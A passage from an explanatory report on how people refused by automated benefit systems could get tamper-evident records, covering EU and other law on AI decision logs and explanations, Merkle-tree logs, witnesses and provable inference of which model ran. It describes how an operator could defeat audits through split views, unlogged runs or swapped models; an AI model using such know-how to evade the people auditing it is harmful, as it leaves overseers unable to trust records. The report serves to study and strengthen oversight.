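Six months is short compared with the disputes described earlier. Gene Lokken's estate sued the year after UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care, and the Michigan litigation took almost nine years. If the benefits agency refused the warehouse worker in January and kept its logs for only the minimum period, it could delete them in July, before a tribunal heard the appeal in October. A court might penalise an agency that destroyed evidence after learning of an appeal, but this would not help someone who appealed late because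 the agency had never sent proper notice, as happened in Michigan.

The phrase "suited to the system's purpose" gives a claimant some grounds to argue that logs should be kept for longer, and a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization, *AI trustworthiness framework*, would strengthen the argument. It provides that if the harm a system might do is irreversible, "log retention shall cover the period until the harm can be identified" and attributed. A benefits agency may reply that the harm is reversible because it can always pay the money back.

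### New dates

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use, because the Act as first adopted gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

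The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU only postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and left them too strict. A claimant could instead object to the postponement itself, which adds 16 months in which the Act does not require the agency to log anything.

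### Does anything require cryptographic protection?

Article 12 of the Act requires a log to exist, but does not require that anyone be able to detect changes to it. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires protection against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This does not cover an agency's own administrator, who is an authorised insider.

Two draft standards add detail. The 2025 version of the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It lists "ensuring that log data is accurate, complete and has not been tampered with" among the activities that logging can include, but in standards "can" describes a possibility, and requirements use "shall". The corresponding requirement is that the organisation shall identify its own needs for protecting integrity and confidentiality, so an agency could decide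 that restricting who can log in is enough. By VDE's account, the organisation's governance rules also determine who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion, which would be difficult for a claimant with a home computer.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one, and its short clause on log protection may still change. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for "a competent authority or provider" to verify that the system was operating as approved. The definition does not mention the person concerned. Even if the final clause named a cryptographic method, providers could comply with the Act in some other way. Following a harmonised standard only creates a presumption of compliance, and the European Commission must first review the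 standard and cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The international one had reached its final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, already calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists the German version as a project. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, had hoped to finish the key standards by the end of 2026. By late October, only the quality management standard had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline. If the logging standard keeps to its schedule, providers will have about six months to apply it before the duties begin, and the Commission must also complete its review in that time.

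### The right to an explanation

The Act gives the person concerned no right to see the logs. Deployers must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 86 lets someone who has suffered a significant adverse decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output. Its start date is less clear, because Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems but depends on the list of uses in Annex III. Claimants may not be able to use the right before December 2027.

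The warehouse worker might learn from such an explanation that a model assessed the medical file and an official agreed with its proposal. The Act does not require the agency to prove that this happened.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, all with safeguards. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

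The word "solely" is a problem because an operator can have an official click "approve" and then say that a human decided. The EU Court of Justice limited a similar workaround in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed her an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

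The benefits agency's vendor is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If officials approve nearly every proposal, the claimant can argue that the proposal was the decision. That argument depends on how often officials disagree with the model and how long they take, which only the agency knows. Another 2023 ruling by the same court, Pankki S (C-579/21), may help a little. The court held that a Finnish bank's customer could learn when and why staff had consulted her data, though usually not which employees had.

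### Trade secrets

The court's second ruling on credit scores, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

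Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court decided that a company making this claim must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The procedure resembles the last step of the protocol by Kroll and colleagues, in which a court orders an operator to open its commitments. A judge who receives an algorithm in a sealed file has to work out whether it is the one "actually applied", because the operator could submit a cleaner version. If the operator had published a commitment to its algorithm before the decision, the judge could check the submitted algorithm against it. Proving that the committed algorithm had produced this customer's score would take a further proof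 or a rerun.

### Reasons for refusing credit, and rules for regulators

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons, either at once or on request. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" as a reason without elaborating.

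This duty is more useful to most people than a log would be, because the letter arrives automatically or on request and anyone can read it. However, the reasons it gives can easily be wrong without anyone noticing. A lender with a complicated model often uses a second program to estimate which factors mattered, and the applicant cannot tell whether the estimate was good. Lenders must keep the application records for 25 months, but an applicant has five years to sue.

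California's civil rights rules on employment set a longer retention period. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep for at least four years the data that an automated decision system used or produced. A rejected applicant has no general right to inspect the data, but it should still exist when a lawyer asks for it. Separate privacy rules will apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including lending, hiring and healthcare. People will be able to ask about the logic and the outcome, but businesses may withhold trade secrets. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, so disputes are likely here too over whether an official who clicks "approve" is really making the decision.

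Canada makes banks and insurers answer to their supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, for the models they use. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including AI, rate each one by risk, and document and monitor it. In July, Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that institutions had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The guideline gives customers no right to see these records.

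| Rule | What the operator must do | Minimum time for keeping records | What the person concerned can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Log events automatically | Six months | No right to the logs |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | The explanation |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Give access to personal data; explain solely automated decisions | None; data must go when no longer needed | A copy of the data and the explanation |
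| US Regulation B | Give the main reasons for refusing credit | 25 months | The reasons |
| California employment rules | Keep the system's data | Four years | Usually only through a legal claim |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Document and monitor models | Left largely to the institution | Nothing directly |

None of these rules requires records to be kept in a way that would let an outsider detect changes. The retention period in California's employment rules comes closest to covering the length of a real dispute, but the employer holds the only copy of the records.

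### Computer evidence in court

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The law was stricter from the mid-1980s, when section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical as computers became more complex. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the older common-law presumption applied again just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon.

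The presumption makes sense for a speedometer, which the driver's lawyer can have tested, but works badly for a large program under its owner's control. To overcome it, a defendant needs evidence of a fault, which is in error logs and lists of known bugs that the other side holds. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed to the Ministry of Justice that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose such material. The ministry ran a call for evidence on reform from January to April 2025. It concerned only criminal cases and would have left out everyday material such as text messages and digital photographs. The call did not itself change the law, and even a complete reform on these lines would not apply in the tribunal that hears benefits appeals.

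If the agency brought an intact tamper-evident log to such a hearing, the judge would know that nobody had changed the entry since a certain date. A valid zero-knowledge proof would also show that the committed program had produced the output. The presumption covers more than the log and the proof show, because "working properly" also means that the program was free of relevant faults. A faulty program runs exactly as written and its proofs are valid, so a judge who treated the proof as confirming the presumption would be accepting that the program had no relevant faults when the agency had not shown this.

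A 2016 Vermont law treats a blockchain record as authentic if a qualified person swears to how it was made, but the presumption does not cover the truth of its contents. EU law also gives cryptographic records a legal advantage without requiring anyone to keep them. Under its regulation on electronic identification and trust services, courts presume that a time stamp from an approved provider shows the right time and that the data attached to it are unchanged. A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in approved electronic ledgers. A benefits agency could use such services today and might well gain the most from them, because the claimant would then have to disprove a record that the law presumes to be intact.

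### Who could check for the claimant?

A computer can check a short proof quickly, but the warehouse worker would need to obtain the proof, find the agency's commitment in a place the agency does not control, run checking software written by someone trustworthy, and understand exactly what the proof establishes. If the worker relies on a green tick on the agency's own website, they are still trusting the agency.

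A union or charity could do this for many people at once. The teachers' union in Houston paid for an expert, and Article 80 of the GDPR lets non-profit bodies represent people in complaints. Such a group could check published proofs and compare its members' receipts, but it could not force the agency to open a commitment. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a data protection authority or a court can see the hidden material, but either may take years to decide. The EU court stage alone took almost three years in that case, which concerned a phone contract.

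For ordinary appeals, it is most practical for the tribunal to run the check. Its staff could do this when the agency files its papers, using software that an independent body maintains, and give both sides a short statement of what the result means. A court-appointed expert would be needed only if the check failed or the claimant disputed the program itself. The rules would also have to set a consequence for an agency that could not produce a record that passed the check. The tribunal could refuse to presume that the computer had worked properly and make the agency prove its case from the original medical papers.

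## How can a decision record be made tamper-evident?

A tribunal can check a decision record only if the agency has protected it since the day of the decision. The methods for protecting it date from the 1980s and 1990s and use only hashes and digital signatures. Adding the parts one at a time to the warehouse worker's case shows why each is needed.

### From a signed record to a published root

When the official approves the refusal, the agency's software assembles the decision record and signs it. The signature stops a hacker or a clerk without the key from changing the record unnoticed. It does not protect against the agency itself, which can edit the record and sign it again.

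A hash chain makes the records depend on one another. Each new hash covers the current record and the hash before it:

h(i) = H( h(i−1) ‖ r(i) )

Here r(i) is record i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits record 500, its hash changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who saved a later hash before the edit can detect it. But if nobody outside the agency did, the agency can hide the edit by recomputing the chain from record 500 onwards, which takes seconds. Checking one record is also laborious, because the claimant would have to work through every later entry.

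A Merkle tree makes the check short. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification for a public log of website certificates, define one that would suit the agency. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. It puts a 0 in front of the data when it hashes a record and a 1 when it hashes a pair, so that nobody can pass off a hash from inside the tree as a record. A log of seven records looks like this:

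```
                root
              /      \
         H1-4          H5-7
        /    \        /    \
     H1-2   H3-4   H5-6    H7
     /  \   /  \   /  \
    H1  H2 H3  H4 H5  H6
```

Suppose the claimant's record is number 4. The agency sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes H3, H1-2 and H5-7. The claimant's software hashes the record to get H4, then combines H4 with H3 to get H3-4, H3-4 with H1-2 to get H1-4, and H1-4 with H5-7. If the final hash equals the published root, the log contains the record exactly as the claimant has it.

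The agency's 2 million records a year need a hash tree with 21 levels, because 2 million lies between 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and 2²¹ (2,097,152). An inclusion proof therefore has at most 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes, and contains nothing readable about other claimants. Doubling the number of records adds one hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites an older design in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

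At the end of each day, the agency signs the root together with the date and the number of records. It sends the signed values to bodies it does not control, such as the court service, an ombudsman and a claimants' union. After that, it cannot change any record in the log without contradicting the root those bodies hold.

### Showing that today's log extends yesterday's

The root changes whenever the agency adds a record, so someone who holds Monday's root and Tuesday's root has two numbers with no visible connection. A consistency proof connects them. Suppose the small log had six records on Monday and gained the seventh on Tuesday. The proof consists of H1-4, H5-6 and H7, and the ombudsman's software uses it as follows:

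1. It combines H1-4 with H5-6. The result should be Monday's root.
2. It combines H5-6 with H7 to get H5-7, and combines H1-4 with that. The result should be Tuesday's root.

The same two hashes, H1-4 and H5-6, went into both roots, so the first six records are unchanged and in the same order. If a clerk had deleted record 2 overnight, the agency could not have produced a valid proof without finding two inputs with the same hash. Laurie and colleagues show that the number of hashes in a proof never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up, plus one. For 2 million records, that limit is 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, and the ombudsman does not need to see any of the cases.

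### What a dishonest agency could still do

The agency might never log a decision, but a receipt can guard against this. In the certificate system, a log that accepts an entry returns a signed, dated promise to include it. Anyone who has seen the promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one shows that the log's operator broke the promise. The agency's refusal letter could carry a similar receipt, with a serial number, the record's hash and the agency's signature. If the agency later produced a different record, the claimant could show that its hash did not match the one the agency had signed. Most people would not notice a missing receipt, so a law might provide that a refusal has no effect without one.

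A receipt does not reveal abandoned attempts. If the agency runs the case five times and files one refusal, the claimant gets a valid receipt for that refusal. Serial numbers help if the software assigns one before each run, because the other four runs then leave entries or gaps. But the agency could still run the model outside the recording software. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design for logging the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools. The recorder is not meant to record every event, and it protects only the events that reach it. The paper suggests using trusted hardware to make bypassing the recorder harder.

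Auditors can find some missing entries by comparing the log with records that other organisations keep. Every benefit payment the treasury makes should match a logged grant, every payment that stops should match a logged decision, and every application number should have a logged outcome. If the vendor charges per run, auditors can also check its invoices against the log. An agency that paid for 2.3 million runs but logged 2 million would have to explain the difference.

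A split view, in which the agency keeps one version of the log for claimants and another for the tribunal, is harder to notice because each version would pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues concede that their proofs do not prevent this, and conclude that people have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism exposes the difference. The usual remedy is a witness, an independent party that co-signs roots. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the ones it signed before. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, the claimant's software can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before it trusts an inclusion proof.

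If only three of ten witnesses have to sign, the agency could have three sign one version of the log and three others sign another. A commenter on a technology forum, agwa, pointed out that anyone monitoring such a log would then need eight signatures, so that at least one witness had signed both what the monitor saw and what everyone else saw. Requiring six signatures for everybody is simpler. Any two groups of six share at least two members, so the agency would have to corrupt at least two witnesses. The monitor must also check that the root is recent, since the agency could hide new entries by continuing to serve an old root.

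A third possibility is that an agency that missed a legal deadline adds a decision today and dates it last month. The date inside the record doesn't prove when it was written, but an outside time stamp on each root fixes the latest time at which the records beneath it could have been written. A decision dated 3 March that first appears under a root stamped on 10 April would stand out. In *Mandato* (2026), another design for AI agents, approved EU providers stamp the roots, which gives the time stamps the legal presumption described earlier. The agency can also prove that a record is not older than its stated date by including in it the latest co-signed root, which nobody could have known beforehand.

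An agency that publishes one root a day has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) draws on industrial experience to suggest that operators publish evidence of high-stakes decisions individually and batch routine ones, which cuts the overhead of publishing by a factor of 10 to 100. Signed receipts reduce the risk of rewriting for anyone who already has one.

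None of this helps if the record was false when the agency wrote it, as with the missing page of the hospital report. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit when an attacker has taken over a computer. The log still protects the older entries, but the attacker can write anything into new ones.

### What the public log of website certificates has shown

The largest test of these methods is Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a key belongs to that site. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with public logs of all certificates, so that website owners could look for ones they had not requested. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises to record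 it in at least two logs, so authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate they issue.

Scale is not an obstacle. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that many of these logs hold more than two billion certificates, a thousand times the benefits agency's yearly total. Five organisations run the logs that contain most of the world's certificates, and several of them, including DigiCert, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo, also issue certificates.

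People do not always check the logs. From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the American company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not respond until September 2025, after outsiders had noticed them. Cloudflare explains the delay in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The company runs such logs and offers customers a monitoring service, but its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Staff also received more alerts than they could keep up with, and had not turned them on for every domain. Employees then misjudged two warnings sent to the company's security programme, and the company responded only after a third appeared on a public mailing list.

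Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and Fina said it had issued them for internal tests. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged, so someone with bad intentions could have kept the certificates out of the logs.

A specialist company missed 12 entries about itself for 18 months, so the warehouse worker is unlikely to do better. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) explains that website owners hire third parties to monitor logs because doing it promptly themselves would mean continuously downloading whole logs. Even those monitors cannot be certain that they have received every certificate, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs.

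Anyone can read a certificate, but the agency's public log would contain only hashes, which makes benefits claims harder to monitor. An outside monitor could check consistency, count the entries and look for gaps, but only someone with access to the files could notice that a refusal looked wrong. Claimants could at least search for entries about themselves. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes an efficient way for users of messaging services to find the encryption keys listed under their name. A similar search by case number would show claimants whether the agency had logged a second run.

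### When does a blockchain add anything?

A public blockchain can also hold the roots. Thousands of computers keep copies, and the rules for adding entries make old ones very hard to change, so everyone sees the same sequence of roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared this arrangement with signed summaries, transparency logs and time-stamping services, all of which require the parties to a dispute to have agreed in advance whose key or service to trust. A blockchain removes that requirement, which is valuable when two companies' AI agents have dealt with each other and the companies later disagree about who authorised what. Where the parties have agreed on an auditor, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

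A benefits agency has little use for a blockchain, because a legislature can name the witnesses by law and claimants don't have to negotiate over them. A blockchain is more useful where the state could put pressure on every domestic witness, for instance in asylum decisions under an authoritarian government. Even then, it can work alongside the other witnesses. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes a program that uses the blockchain as an additional witness to an ordinary log.

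Publishing roots this way would cost the agency little. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed to record a root and assumed a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency. Publishing 1,000 roots would then cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those prices, an agency publishing one root a day, about 250 a year, would spend about $1,700 a year on Ethereum or less than a dollar a year on the cheaper network. But the blockchain stores only the roots. Someone still has to keep the case files and proofs available, and the claimant has to know which blockchain account belongs to the agency.

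### How much the logging slows things down

Two recent studies measured the overhead of keeping such records for AI systems. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) asked when a system can correctly tell its user that a record exists. Computers often report data as saved while it is still in temporary memory, where a power cut would erase it. The agency could therefore send a letter with a valid receipt for a record it no longer has. Beshane's prototype issues a signed receipt that shows whether the computer had confirmed writing the record to permanent storage.

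On an Apple M4 Pro chip with four parallel workers, the prototype handled about 27,200 requests a second when it did not wait for storage, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for storage after every record, it handled about 242 a second and the median delay rose to 16 milliseconds. Adding workers did not help, because records must be written in a single order. The slower, safer setting could still log the benefits agency's 8,000 daily decisions in 33 seconds. Building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds.

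These figures deserve some confidence because Beshane fixed the main comparison in advance and repeated each condition 20 times. Beshane also discloses that the prototype behind an earlier paper on the same system did not reproduce that paper's performance claims. But the test used one simple text-matching rule on one computer, with no language model or network. Beshane acknowledges that a dishonest holder of the signing key could still create a split view, leave out records not yet in a tree, or restore an older copy of the whole log.

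The Agent Flight Recorder links events in a hash chain, groups them into Merkle trees of 100 and publishes the trees' roots on a blockchain. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. At one event per decision, the agency would need about a gigabyte a year. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Plain logging detected none of the changes. The hash chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected those as well, but only the published roots revealed a split view.

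The perfect detection rates mostly confirm that the code works, since the mathematics already guarantees them. The main limitation, which the paper admits, is that a program generated nearly all the events. The only real ones were 38 actions from five runs of a coding agent, and none involved a human approval, the part of the record that matters most in the UnitedHealth litigation. The study also did not compare the blockchain with a simpler alternative, such as signed roots held by an auditor.

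Other prototypes give similar figures. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 22 microseconds per event, and Kao's fixed-size records take 28.

| Design | Time per record | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | 0.022 ms | One processor core, 10,000 events |
| Kao | 0.028 ms | Average on one thread, synthetic events |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.048 ms | Median, synthetic events |
| Beshane, not waiting for storage | 0.14 ms | Median, four workers |
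| Beshane, waiting for storage | 16 ms | Median, four workers |

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) warns that published logging benchmarks typically use tiny records, often a single 32-byte hash, and that overhead rises with record size. The warehouse worker's file might contain dozens of scanned pages, all of which the agency would have to hash. But hashing them should take far less time than the model needs to read them, so speed is a poor reason not to keep a tamper-evident log.

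### A permanent log and the right to be forgotten

Data protection law is a more serious obstacle. The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but deleting a record's hash would break the log. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this conflict in July 2026 in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The guidelines are mainly about blockchains that several organisations share, but the board expects the safeguards to be useful for others too.

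A hash can be personal data because people can often guess what it stands for, as they could with "grant" and "refuse". Putting each claimant's nine-digit identity number in front of the outcome would not prevent this, because an ordinary computer could try all 2 billion possibilities within minutes and learn the outcome of every claim. A commitment's secret random number prevents the guessing, but the EDPB still counts the hash as personal data because the agency holds both the file and the random number and can connect them.

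The position is less clear for people who cannot make that connection. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that data stripped of names is not necessarily personal data for everyone, since some recipients may have no means of identifying anyone. A witness that receives only roots probably has no such means, but the agency does, and its duties remain. The law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the board for not explaining when, after this ruling, hashing might make data anonymous.

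The EDPB advises keeping the contents off the blockchain and storing only a commitment or a keyed hash on it. It advises against storing even encrypted files there, since encryption that is safe today may not stay safe for as long as the blockchain lasts. It also recommends other tools for anyone who does not need a blockchain's strong integrity. The public part of the log can also leak information through the length of records. Kao notes that a longer record may indicate medical images or long clinical notes, which is why all of Kao's records are the same size.

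The contents are stored separately, so the agency can encrypt each case file under its own key. When the legal retention period ends, it erases the case by deleting the key and the random number. Any backup copies become unreadable, and the hash in the tree can no longer be linked to anyone. The hash stays in place, so every other claimant's proof still works.

In the Agent Flight Recorder, the software calculates each event's key from a key shared by the whole batch. An auditor can therefore receive the keys to three events without being able to read the rest. But deleting one event's key doesn't make that event unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can calculate the deleted key again. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. The agency could avoid this problem by generating a separate random key for each case, and 2 million keys of 32 bytes would take up only 64 megabytes.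 Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR in every case.

Corrections are usually simpler. If the earnings figure in the file belonged to someone else, the agency can add an entry that cancels the old one. The EDPB accepts this in some cases, but in others the law may require the agency to erase the wrong figure. A claimant who is appealing may want the agency to keep it as evidence of what data the model used.

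A dishonest agency could also abuse erasure by destroying the key to an embarrassing file before the appeal and saying that it was protecting the claimant's privacy. The log would prove that a record had existed but not what it contained. The agency should therefore log each erasure with the reason and the name of the official who ordered it. The claimant should also receive a full copy of the record, including the random number, at the time of the decision, and an inclusion proof as soon as the day's root is published. The proof is small enough to fit in a QR code on a letter. As long as the witnesses keep their roots, a claimant with a copy and a proof can show a tribunal what the agency recorded, even after the agency has erased its file.

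## How can an operator prove which model produced a decision?

The log entry for the warehouse worker's refusal gives the model's name and version number. The agency can write that entry in good faith and still be wrong, because the model runs on the vendor's computers and the agency sees only the text it returns. Provable inference gives a tribunal better evidence than a version number by proving that a committed model produced a given output from a given input.

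### Why the audited model may not be the one that runs

An auditor may test and approve a model in January, but by June the vendor may be answering with something else. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes providers that swap in a cheaper model, compress the approved one more heavily, or return stored answers without running anything. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds a routing service that substitutes a model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the output on its way to the user. Reading the output is not enough to identify the model, since a cheap model can also write a fluent refusal. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that the auditor cannot tell either, because nothing confirms that the provider serves the model the auditor tested.

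This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In August and September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's service give some users worse answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they score every possible next token. One of the faults was in the step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens, called top-K. On some of the company's chips, this step occasionally returned the wrong tokens and could drop the one the model had scored highest. Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed the decline that users reported. Theorem Labs later used the fault to demonstrate a testing method in *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, and argued that teams with limited testing budgets miss rare faults until customers run into them. The top-K fault did not change the model's weights, so an auditor who compared them with an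 approved copy would have found no difference.

### Commit to the weights and turn them into integers

The vendor, as the prover, first commits to the model's weights. In Wang's design, the commitment is the root of a Merkle tree built over the weights. The agency would record this root in its log, and the auditor would print it in the audit report. Without the auditor's copy, a later proof would show that some fixed model produced the refusal, but not that this model had passed the audit.

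The prover then has to change the model's arithmetic. Language models normally calculate with decimal numbers that the computer rounds after every operation, and a proof of such a calculation has to account for each rounding. Proof systems instead work in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p−1, where p is prime and any result of p or more wraps round to the start, like hours on a clock. Addition and multiplication in a field are exact, and because p is prime, division by any number except 0 is possible.

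Quantisation moves the model into this setting. The prover finds the largest value in a group of numbers, ignoring signs, and sets a scale

s = (largest value) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where b is the number of bits per integer. It then divides each number by s and rounds. With 8 bits and a largest value of 1.27, the scale is 0.01, so a weight of 0.384 becomes the integer 38.

In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimated how much time it saves to use integers instead of decimal numbers in these proofs. They tested the seven matrix products in one of the 48 blocks of Qwen2.5-14B, an open Chinese model with 14 billion parameters, for a single input token. Proving these products took 95 seconds with integers and would have taken about 34 hours with decimal numbers. They extrapolated the second figure from a small part of each product because the full proof required too much computation.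 For all 48 blocks, the totals would be about 76 minutes with integers and 67 days with decimal numbers.

Rounding can damage the model. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that storing the weights in 8 bits made little difference. But when they stored the intermediate results in 8 bits, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose more than tenfold for most models. Most needed 12 or 14 bits to perform normally.

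### Check a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product much faster than by recalculating it. Take p = 101 and suppose the vendor states that A times B equals C:

```
A = | 2  1 |     B = | 5  2 |     C = | 11  10 |
    | 3  4 |         | 1  6 |         | 19  30 |
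```

The verifier, who could be the tribunal's clerk, picks a random pair of field elements r, say (7, 3), and calculates both A(Br) and Cr:

- Br = (5×7 + 2×3, 1×7 + 6×3) = (41, 25)
- A(Br) = (2×41 + 1×25, 3×41 + 4×25) = (107, 223), which wraps round to (6, 21)
- Cr = (11×7 + 10×3, 19×7 + 30×3) = (107, 223), which also wraps round to (6, 21)

The results agree, so the verifier accepts C. If the vendor had written 31 instead of 30, Cr would have been (107, 226), which is (6, 24) modulo 101, and the verifier would have rejected C.

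A wrong C can pass by luck, but the chance is at most 1 in p. Let D be the difference between the stated C and the true product AB. The test passes only if Dr is zero in both places. If C is wrong, at least one row of D contains a number other than zero. Call that row (d₁, d₂) and suppose that d₁ is not zero. The row gives zero only if

d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0, which means r₁ = −d₂r₂ / d₁.

For any r₂, exactly one of the p possible values of r₁ satisfies this equation. The verifier picks r₁ at random, so the chance of picking that value is 1/p. If d₁ is zero, then d₂ is not, and the same argument applies to r₂. A second wrong row cannot make C more likely to pass. In the example with 31, D is zero except for a 1 in the bottom right corner, so the check misses the error only if r₂ = 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance.

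The argument works for matrices of any size, and the saving grows as they get larger. Qwen2.5-14B uses matrices 5,120 numbers wide. Multiplying two square matrices of that width takes about 134 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while the check takes about 79 million.

The check is reliable only if the verifier chooses r after the prover has fixed C. A vendor that knew in advance that r would be (7, 3) could add 3 to the bottom left entry of C and subtract 7 from the bottom right one. The bottom row would then be (22, 23), and the altered matrix would pass because 22×7 + 23×3 is still 223.

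### What a SNARK adds

The claimant cannot run Freivalds' check on the agency's model because the check requires the model's matrices, which are secret and contain billions of numbers. A SNARK also tests at a random point but leaves the matrices with the prover.

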